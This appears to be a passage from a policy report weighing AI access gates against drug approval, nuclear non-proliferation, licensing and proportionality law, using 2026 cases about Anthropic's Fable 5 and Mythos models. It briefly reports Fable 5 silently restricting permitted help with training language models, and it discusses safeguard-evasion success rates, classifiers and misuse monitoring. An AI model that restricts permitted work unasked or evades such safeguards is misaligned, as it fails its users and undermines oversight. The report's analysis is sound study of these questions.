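A small AI developer could in theory sell a promising model to a large one, which would take it through a release gate. But a drug company can negotiate for a year because its patent on the molecule lasts 20 years from filing. A model may lose its lead in a few months, so the buyer would gain by waiting.

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies without repeating the trials. They have to show that their product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. This makes it cheaper to enter the market, and prices usually fall. An AI regulator could likewise shorten its review of any model no more capable than one it had already approved. Deciding that two models are equivalent would be harder, since models with the same test scores can pose different dangers.

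The market also helps to enforce drug approval. Insurers generally pay only for drugs on their lists, so an illegal seller has trouble reaching ordinary patients. Someone who offers an unapproved open-weight model can reach users without a doctor, insurer or pharmacy. Even with these advantages, the FDA has struggled to make companies complete the tests they promised to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies. An AI regulator that grants provisional certificates in return for later tests should expect the same problem unless the certificates lapse when the tests are late.

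Patients who cannot wait for approval may get an unapproved drug through expanded access. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease, no satisfactory alternative treatment and no way to join a clinical trial. The doctor asks the company to supply the drug and the FDA to allow its use, which the FDA can do by telephone in an emergency. The FDA allows nearly all requests, but it can't make the company supply the drug. A company may refuse because it has too little of the drug, or because it fears that a very sick patient's death would count against its application for approval.

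Expanded access to experimental drugs depends on need, whereas the AI companies' programmes depend mostly on credentials. A hospital under cyberattack might qualify on need but never on its record, and it would have to get an answer within hours. The drug system is hard to copy for AI, however, because an experimental drug mainly endangers the patient who agreed to take it, while a model given to an impostor endangers other people. An AI programme would therefore need somebody, perhaps a national cybersecurity agency or an established incident-response firm, to confirm the emergency as the doctor does for a drug. The drug system also does not guarantee access, because the manufacturer can refuse.

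### The treaty with two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, is the clearest example of a permanent division. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. No other state can join the group by behaving well or meeting a technical standard. India first tested a device in 1974, so the treaty would admit it only as a state without nuclear weapons.

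Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and commits members to cooperate in spreading it. All members, including the five with weapons, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members without weapons also benefit from one another's promises, whatever the five do, because none of them needs to build a bomb for fear that a neighbour will.

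President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American and Soviet protection of allies probably explains part of the difference, but some states have also given up weapons. South Africa dismantled its own before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

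The promise of disarmament has been less successful. Together, the five have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, but none has given up its arsenal, and the treaty sets no deadline. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire. Many of them later negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

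Countries may therefore accept a lower status if their rivals accept it too and if they get something in return. The Commerce Department's June directive offered foreigners neither. Of the proposals for AI, Leicht's exchange of energy for access is closest to the treaty's bargain. Unlike the promise of disarmament, it gives the weaker side a way to respond to a breach.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the point that matters most for enforcement. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Someone can copy a model's weights in hours, and the owner still has them. Exclusion would also do more harm in AI. A country without nuclear weapons can still have electricity, medicine and industry, but one without general-purpose models could lose ground in all three. Even in nuclear technology, the line between civilian and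 military use is blurred, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The ability to find and exploit software flaws is similarly hard to classify.

### When licensing entrenched insiders

Insiders kept their advantage most reliably when they did not have to pass the test. State legislatures exempted existing practitioners, and the five nuclear powers qualified because they had tested a weapon before a cutoff date. In drug approval, by contrast, a company with 50 approved drugs must still run trials for the next one, just as a start-up must, though it has more money, experience and familiarity with the regulator. If AI companies made long-standing partners requalify for each new model on the same terms as newcomers, joining an early programme would bring less of an advantage.

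The effect of a licensing requirement on access depended on whether it gave customers or employers information they needed, as well as on how difficult it was to meet. Requiring a fifth year of study kept some people out of accounting without making those who qualified better accountants, while banning felons raised the pay of men whom employers had wrongly suspected of having a felony record. Requirements also did less harm to newcomers when they were eased over time, as they are for generic drugs, than when they were tightened, as they were in the occupations that Han and Kleiner studied. Access requirements for an AI capability that open models already have should be eased or removed.

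Gatekeepers' own interests also affect access. In many American occupations, licence holders sit on the board that sets the requirements, and each applicant they refuse is one fewer competitor. Anthropic earns money from each customer it admits, so it has less reason to keep user numbers low unless it is short of chips. Its partners might prefer a smaller group, but they do not decide who joins. Compute and release gates more closely resemble these licensing boards if established developers help write the tests, because the applicants would be their competitors.

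## Legal tests for restrictions on access

How closely a court examines a licensing rule depends on the right the rule restricts. A state seldom has to convince a judge that licensing dental assistants is worth the burden, but it would quickly lose in court if it required a licence to publish a newspaper. The right at stake matters just as much for a licence to train, sell or use an AI model.

Judges in Canada, Europe and many other places test restrictions on basic rights for proportionality. American judges pick one of three standards, from very lenient to very strict, and their choice often settles the case. Both approaches bind governments, so a researcher whom Anthropic turns away can't use them against the company, which may generally choose its own customers. If officials chose the customers, as some accounts say they did for GPT-5.6, a rejected applicant would have to prove that before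 using either approach.

### Proportionality in four steps

Chief Justice Brian Dickson's judgment in *R v Oakes* (1986) set Canada's standard test for whether a limit on a right is justified. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows "reasonable limits" on rights if they can be justified in a free and democratic society. Police in Ontario had caught David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada found that this rule violated the presumption of innocence. The government's aim of reducing drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right, but the rule failed the test because possessing a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of dealing in it.

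Britain's Supreme Court used much the same test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had forbidden British financial firms to do business with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it accused of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed summarised the test as four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
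3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Do the measure's effects on the people it restricts outweigh its contribution to the aim?

Five of the nine judges struck down the ban because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank when the risk it cited applied to Iranian banks generally. Lord Reed himself dissented, because he thought judges should defer more to ministers on national security. Judges who apply the same four questions can therefore still disagree about how far to trust the government's account of a danger.

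Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar test and adds two conditions. A limit must be "provided for by law", which EU judges take to require clear rules with foreseeable effects. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, so a government cannot abolish a right, however good its reasons. The Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as freedom of expression. An AI company in the EU could therefore demand that an access restriction be proportionate without arguing that its model is a form of speech, although judges give governments more latitude over business than over speech.

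Lord Reed's question about less intrusive measures is known as the necessity test, and its result can depend on how a judge reads "unacceptably". Suppose that vetting every user of a model would prevent 100 attacks a year and shut out 1,000 honest people, while monitoring users without vetting them would prevent 95 attacks and shut out 50. If the milder measure had to work equally well, vetting would pass the test, because monitoring lets through five more attacks. Lord Reed's wording allows a judge to decide that five more attacks a year are acceptable and to strike vetting down as unnecessary.

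If vetting passes the earlier tests, the judge must weigh its benefits against its harms, and the result depends on what vetting is compared with. Compared with no restriction, vetting prevents 100 attacks and excludes 1,000 people. Compared with monitoring, it prevents five more attacks and excludes 950 more people. Israel's Supreme Court compared a measure with a milder alternative in 2004, when villagers around Beit Sourik challenged the route of the separation barrier. The judges accepted the military commander's view that his route was safer than one proposed by a group of retired officers, but they ordered him to change it because the small gain in security did not justify the much greater harm to farmers cut off from their land.

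Critics want judges to leave this balancing to elected politicians, because the harm from attacks and the harm from excluding people have no common unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared such exercises to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The Canadian scholar Peter Hogg thought the step redundant because, if an aim is important enough to justify limiting a right and nothing milder would achieve it, a judge has little left to decide. Defenders reply that without this step a government could impose almost any burden for a tiny gain in safety, provided that nothing milder achieved the same gain.

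### Three American standards

American judges have no general balancing step. They do most of the work by choosing how strictly to examine a law.

| Standard | The government's aim must be | The law must be | Must the government choose the mildest effective measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Legitimate | Rationally related to the aim | No |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important | Substantially related to the aim | No, but it must not restrict much more speech than it needs to |
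| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | Narrowly tailored to the aim | Yes, if the law restricts speech because of its content |

Rational basis review applies to most economic regulation, including most occupational licences. Mark and Scher explain that a judge need not look for the legislature's actual reason, because any conceivable justification is enough. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), opticians challenged an Oklahoma law that stopped them from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye specialist. The Supreme Court conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but upheld it on the grounds that the legislature should weigh the advantages and disadvantages.

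Strict scrutiny is very different, as *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) shows. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to let children see sexual material harmful to them. A site could protect itself by checking visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law suspended, because parents could install filtering software instead. Filters let adults read without identifying themselves and worked on foreign sites, which the law could hardly reach.

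Justice Stephen Breyer objected that filters already existed when Congress acted, and that the problem had persisted anyway. He argued that if existing tools count as an alternative, a judge can always find that doing nothing is less restrictive. A court would face the same difficulty if opponents of a restriction on AI access proposed ordinary security measures, such as prompt patching, as the less restrictive alternative.

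*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much the choice of standard matters. Texas required websites to check every visitor's age, for instance by government ID, if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The appeal court applied rational basis review and upheld the age-check requirement. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and also upheld it, by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking age is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults was therefore only incidental. Texas did not have to show that filters would fail. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the law burdened adults' reading because of its content and should have faced strict scrutiny, though she thought it might have passed.

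Texas has since gone further with an age-verification law for app stores. Federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025, comparing it to making every bookstore check every customer's age at the door. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Won’t Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law*, an appeal court put his ruling on hold in June 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. That refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

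These decisions make it harder to argue that asking an adult for identification is unlawful in itself. They give less support to a gatekeeper that also judges the applicant's employer and track record. Any adult with the right document can pass an age check, but an independent security researcher can prove his identity and still fail Anthropic's Red Team vetting. Thomas's reasoning also depended on children having no right to the material, and no comparable group of adults lacks the right to use a programming assistant.

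### Is access to a model a protected right?

Usefulness alone does not make something a constitutional right in the United States, even when it might save a life. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a patients' group argued that terminally ill people had a right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. The full federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim by eight votes to two. It found that the right was not deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, which included a long history of drug regulation. The court therefore applied rational basis review, and the drug rules passed.

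A firm that wants the best model for its business has a weaker claim than a dying patient. Mark and Scher find no right to technological innovation in American history and tradition. Congress can still create rights by statute that judges do not find in the Constitution, as it did with the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses seek early-stage drugs without the FDA's permission.

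People refused access have a better argument based on freedom of speech. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. He sued. By the time a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in *Bernstein* (1999), the licences had passed to the Commerce Department, which would later also be in charge of exports of Fable 5.

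In *Bernstein*, two of the three judges found that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech. They struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. But the court withdrew this opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

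Later courts have disagreed about how to treat code that both expresses ideas and does things. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that source code is protected speech. Under that ruling, what the code can do affects how strong the government's reasons for regulating it are. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the code's function first, and rejected a challenge to a New Jersey law by Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes digital files for 3D-printing guns. The law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer, which amounts to a user gate on code.

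According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code could be protected speech but found that the company had not shown its files to be expressive enough. In August, the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger* (Blackman and Flores, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). They argue that the files convey technical, artistic and political information, as blueprints do, and cannot make a gun without further software, equipment and human judgement. New Jersey would have to justify its law under the Cincinnati rule, but under the Philadelphia rule it need not answer the free speech claim until the company has shown what the files express.

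Model weights would have trouble qualifying for protection under the Philadelphia rule, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what their author thinks. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by comparing weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which in their reading *Bernstein* left unprotected. The *Bernstein* panel itself said only that much software is surely not expressive. Mark and Scher expect training algorithms to have a stronger claim to protection, since engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another. A regulator might therefore be able to stop a company from publishing a model but not from publishing a paper on how to train one.

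User gates give rise to a different claim because they limit what a person can ask and read. Mark and Scher think that text someone produces with a model counts as that person's speech. They also point out that the First Amendment protects listeners, even when the speaker is a foreign propagandist. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a scheme similar to a user gate. The post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down, although the card took only a moment to fill in.

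This protection covers explanations better than actions. A model's essay on network security is text for a reader, but a judge would probably treat a model breaking into a company's network as conduct. Code that exploits a flaw falls somewhere in between, and the strictest cyber gates restrict this kind of code.

### Mark and Scher on approval regulation

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that judges will give AI models a high level of protection, and to design approval schemes that courts would still uphold. A ban on publication is the hardest restraint to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print classified documents about the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Mark and Scher draw from the case the standard that a ban is justified only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate,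 and irreparable damage". In 1979, a judge in Wisconsin found the danger serious enough to bar *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

A licensing scheme is easier to defend, because it does not prohibit anything for good. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that it needs if it restricts speech:

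- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a judge;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

Critics of the 2026 gates demand much the same safeguards on grounds of fairness. A gate with a secret threshold would fail the first of these even if it achieved its purpose.

A judge would examine the scheme more strictly if its safety tests depend on what a model says. A rule against models that seek power or evade their operators looks like a rule about conduct. A rule that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen restricts a topic, so it would face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented an American group from teaching designated terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, and it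 did not require proof that the organisations were about to attack. By analogy, a government could restrict a model before anyone had used it to do harm.

Mark and Scher see a greater obstacle in administrative law. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. They conclude that no agency has such authority over the release of AI models, so Congress would have to pass a law.

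The agency would also be slow. A significant new rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 in public consultation and 90 in a final review, a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. Anthropic released four Mythos models in less time this year. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. But outsiders also learn what a rule will require through public consultation.

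Due process limits how the government may take a licence away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which Mark and Scher cite, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might have been at fault. In an emergency, officials may act first and hear objections later, as Chicago did when it seized diseased food in the early 1900s. Mark and Scher also recommend licences that lapse unless renewed, because a permanent licence would give the developer a stronger legal claim to keep it.

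A company in Bank Mellat's position would have a harder time in the United States. To win on equal protection grounds, it would have to show that the government had treated it differently from similar companies without any rational basis. In 2000 the Supreme Court let such a claim proceed from a landowner who alleged that her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. However, an agency that recorded a plausible reason for its decision would usually defeat such a claim.

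The analysis has several gaps:

- Mark and Scher leave out the Takings Clause, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. A developer that spent $100 million on a model and then could not release it would probably ask for compensation.
- They do not settle whether safety tests are neutral about content, so they cannot say which standard of scrutiny applies.
- They concentrate on developers. A rejected user, who has no model to publish and no licence to lose, gets little attention.

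They also did not consider export-control law as a source of licensing power. Nine months after they wrote that no agency had the authority, the Commerce Department used that law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company might have used their argument to challenge the directive, on the grounds that Congress passed the export laws to control what leaves the country and may not have meant them to decide which AI products Americans can use. The department could have replied that the directive, on its face, applied only to foreigners.

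### Right-to-compute laws

Montana was the first state to create a statutory right to compute, which judges might never find in the Constitution. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). *Right to compute* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or lawfully using computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a judge would treat the computing as speech.

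Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) reserves the word "compelling" for supremely important aims of public protection that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". Under federal law, by contrast, an aim can be compelling even if a less restrictive measure would achieve it. Montana's definition has no phrase like Lord Reed's "unacceptably compromising", so a judge would have to decide whether a less restrictive measure that works almost as well defeats the restriction.

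The act covers government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and this wording is also ambiguous. It could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the strict standard applies only to restrictions that do. The legislature's findings favour the broader reading, because they derive a fundamental right to own and use technological tools from the property and expression clauses of Montana's constitution (Montana Code Annotated, *Legislative findings*, 2025).

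The act would help someone in Montana who runs an open-weight model on his own computer if the state or a city tried to stop him. It would not help against a federal restriction, since federal law overrides state law. Nor would it help a customer whom Anthropic refused. Montana's legislature could also pass a later law that departs from the standard, because a statute, unlike a constitution, cannot bind future legislators.

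New Hampshire considered protecting computing by statute and by constitutional amendment. Its legislators sent a similar bill, HB 1124, for further study instead of passing it, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records. The amendment would have been harder to reverse, but the state's House rejected it. As LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) summarises, it provided only that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", so judges would have had to decide which restrictions it allowed.

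### Lawsuits over access in 2026

The June directive led to one customer lawsuit and no ruling. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company's development team in Canada had lost access to Anthropic's models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would keep any lead they gained while it waited. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under export control, economic emergency and administrative procedure laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

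The government lifted the directive a week later, and Legion dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). American judges sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a court to hear it. A 19-day restriction seems a good candidate for this exception, but Legion did not ask the court to apply it.

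Legion's suit might not have succeeded on the merits either. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual right to challenge an agency in court, which would have been a serious obstacle to Legion's administrative-procedure claim. Anthropic, which the directive named, did not join the suit. It was negotiating the return of its models at the time, and told reporters that it was grateful for the administration's help in resolving the matter.

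Other lawsuits touch on access only indirectly. Protect Democracy sued over what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If it won, the public would see the August framework, but the judge would not have decided whether the framework is lawful. In November, four nonprofits asked for the opposite of what Legion wanted. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a SpaceX company over the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe.

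The one significant ruling against the government concerned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that calling it a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation". The judge examined the evidence even though the government invoked national security, but did not decide whether officials may choose who uses a model.

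## Applying the tests to the three gates

No judge in the 2026 lawsuits applied a four-step proportionality test to an AI access gate. Applying one in this report requires a specific aim, because a restriction can be necessary for one purpose and pointless for another. The aim here is to prevent serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons.

That aim easily passes the first step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports the company's own assessment that the model could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. But a gatekeeper can't use this aim to justify every restriction it imposes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, and users could not see when the limit applied. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the limit visible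 (Fortune, 2026). Training language models contributes at most indirectly to an attack on a power grid, so that limit needs its own justification.

### What the delay is worth

The suitability step requires only that a measure contribute to its aim. All three gates do so mainly by delaying people. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a gate on a hosted model keeps a capability from most attackers for roughly that long. The delay prevents harm permanently only if someone uses the time to fix software or prepare in other ways.

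A month of delay helps defenders most under a user gate, because vetted defenders can work with the model that attackers lack. Under a release gate, nobody outside the developer has the model unless the developer shares it with partners, as the June executive order envisaged. Under a compute gate, the model does not exist yet, so defenders can only do what they could have done anyway.

Defenders with access used the time well at first. A month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

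Fixing flaws has gone more slowly. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws it reports to software maintainers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his counts. After seven months the ledger held 5,276 distinct, valid flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them, another 4,866 were with the maintainers, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193. At that rate, 31 fixes a month, the maintainers would need 13 years to clear the 4,866. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November.

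Anthropic's dashboard leaves out much of the work. It counted 37,966 findings by November, but partners had verified 129,000 flaws by July, so it can't include most of what they found in their own products. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws. Mosk found that Glasswing firms disclosed twice as many flaws as before and fixed reported ones just as quickly, which also suggests that much work was done. Companies with security staff seem to have used the head start, while volunteers who maintain open-source software mostly have not. Many companies also take weeks or months to patch a flaw after its disclosure, and security experts in Alspach (2026), *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, describe uneven progress.

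Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, in which case the delay protected less than it seemed to.

Biology is a harder case because people cannot be patched the way software can. OpenAI has begun to sponsor access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for trusted developers of defences against biological threats, under a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. But even the fastest vaccine programme so far, for Covid-19, took most of a year, so a gate that gives defenders four to seven months does little for biological defence. The gate has to keep the capability out of reach for longer, and a gate on hosted models cannot do that once someone publishes equivalent weights.

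A compute gate has the weakest link to the aim. Toh and Jain call training compute a coarse measure whose relation to capability changes as algorithms improve, and they would use it only to set a minimum level of control. A large training run is poor evidence that a model will be good at biology, much as possession was poor evidence of drug dealing in *Oakes*, and a smaller run on specialised data may produce a more dangerous model. Most judges would still pass all three gates at this step, because the test is easy to meet.

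### Milder measures

The necessity step is harder to pass. Six measures short of a full gate could serve the same aim. Since a developer can use several at once, the fair comparison is between a gate and the best combination of them.

#### Blocking only the dangerous functions

A developer can release a model to everyone and refuse only certain requests. Anthropic does this with classifiers that sort cyber requests into four groups, which Anthropic has described in some detail:

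- *Prohibited use* includes ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of physical systems.
- *High-risk dual use* includes much of what security professionals do every day, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences.
- *Low-risk dual use* includes finding flaws that other available models can also find.
- *Benign use* includes fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

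On Fable 5, the classifiers are meant to block the first two groups and let benign requests through. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, because Anthropic sets a margin of safety around the dangerous ones.

This approach has done fairly well in tests. In Anthropic's automated tests in 2025, its first such classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents a newer design that refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic and gave strong protection during more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it. Both sets of figures come from the classifiers' developers.

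A safeguard that affects only one request in 2,000 overall can still burden one profession heavily, because those requests may include most of what a virologist asks. In the extreme case of Fable 5, the safeguards at launch blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a weaker model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. The safeguards still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

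Blocking was nevertheless milder than holding Fable 5 back until Anthropic had more precise biology safeguards, which Anthropic estimates would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. Whether a restriction is necessary can also change quickly as cyber safeguards improve. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-class models. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it thought strong enough for the public, though they were too blunt for security professionals. Restricting the whole model to chosen partners may therefore have been necessary in April and unnecessary by June.

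The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June is harder to defend. It led Anthropic to cut off every user at first, including security teams, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the resulting frustration. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days, during which Anthropic built a classifier that blocked the reported technique. Restricting the model for a few days while Anthropic built the classifier might have been justifiable. But the old safeguards were already strong, according to the government's own testers, and weaker models on sale could do the same task.

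Developers can also restrict what a model returns. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasons that the risk comes mainly from users who can steer the model directly. A hospital that needs a patch loses little under this arrangement, but a penetration tester needs to steer the model.

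#### Checking identity for those functions alone

According to Anthropic, a penetration tester differs from a criminal in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't establish either from the wording of a request, so some check on users is hard to avoid if anyone is to have these functions. But the check need not cover the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so an accountant can use one without proving anything while a tester applies for the other. Helton compares the programme to banks' checks on their customers, and banks also reserve deeper review for riskier customers.

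Delays are modest where the route exists, though Anthropic reports that high demand has slowed its reviews for Red Team Access. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait.

Identity checks also reduce privacy. Techzine reports that when Anthropic checks the identity of individual consumers, it may store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's facial geometry. It is unclear what happens to consumers who refuse.

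In biology the route is narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites only vetted organisations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. There, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic has opened its own verification programme for life-science professionals. A programme limited to institutions is of little use to an independent biologist, however good her work.

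#### A staged release with an end date

A developer can give defenders a head start and announce when it will end. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 11 days, and Google held back Argon for 13. These periods were long enough to find flaws, since Glasswing's partners found thousands in their first month, but too short for many companies to install patches.

If a typical firm takes 30 days to find its worst flaws with a new model and 60 days to patch them, it needs a 90-day head start. OpenAI claimed to have matched Mythos Preview on one test of ability after 80 days, so a 90-day stage would last about as long as the advantage it protects. Anthropic promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days, but it set no date for ending the restriction and said only that it intended the work to continue for many months. An end date would have forced it to explain any extension.

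The case for an end date is weaker in biology, because the delay is not meant to allow time for patching. A stage could instead end when a specified safeguard passes a specified test.

#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Providers can also watch how people use a model and close the accounts of those who misuse it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to detect new attacks and misuse spread over several requests. Customers lose some confidentiality as a result. Some organisations are exempt and can use the cyber programme internally without having their data retained, so this kind of monitoring doesn't cover every vetted user.

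Monitoring makes blocking more effective. If 4.4% of attempts to get past a safeguard succeed, and attempts are independent, a persistent person has about an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts. If the provider closes the account after three attempts, the chance is about 13%. Assuming independence is a simplification, but the calculation shows why a developer would want both monitoring and blocking.

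The value of monitoring depends on the kind of attack. Breaking into a network usually takes many requests, which gives the provider several chances to notice. Someone who wants a single piece of biological advice may get it before anyone reviews the request.

#### Liability

If a developer had to pay for the harm that users do with its models, it would have a reason to take care even if it didn't need permission to operate. This works best for harms the developer can afford. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a small risk of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. It can lose at most $50 billion, so it bears only 5% of the expected cost. Insurance could raise that share, but no insurer would readily cover the whole trillion.

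Liability also comes after years of litigation and does little to deter a criminal whom the police can't find. It isn't clearly milder than a gate in practice either, because a company that feared lawsuits enough might vet everyone. Helton could not tell whether Anthropic vets security users out of concern for safety or to avoid blame for future breaches.

#### Hardening the likely targets

Better-defended software and institutions reduce harm no matter who has the model. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. That is about $7,200 for each of the 4,866 flaws awaiting a fix in November. But usage credits may be the wrong remedy, because people have to read the reports. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains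 the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from the company. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 described no vulnerability, and confirmed six as low in severity.

Paying maintainers for their time would probably do more than additional scanning, and it would also help against attacks that use no AI. But hardening is slow, which is the reason to combine it with a delay.

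### What survives the comparison

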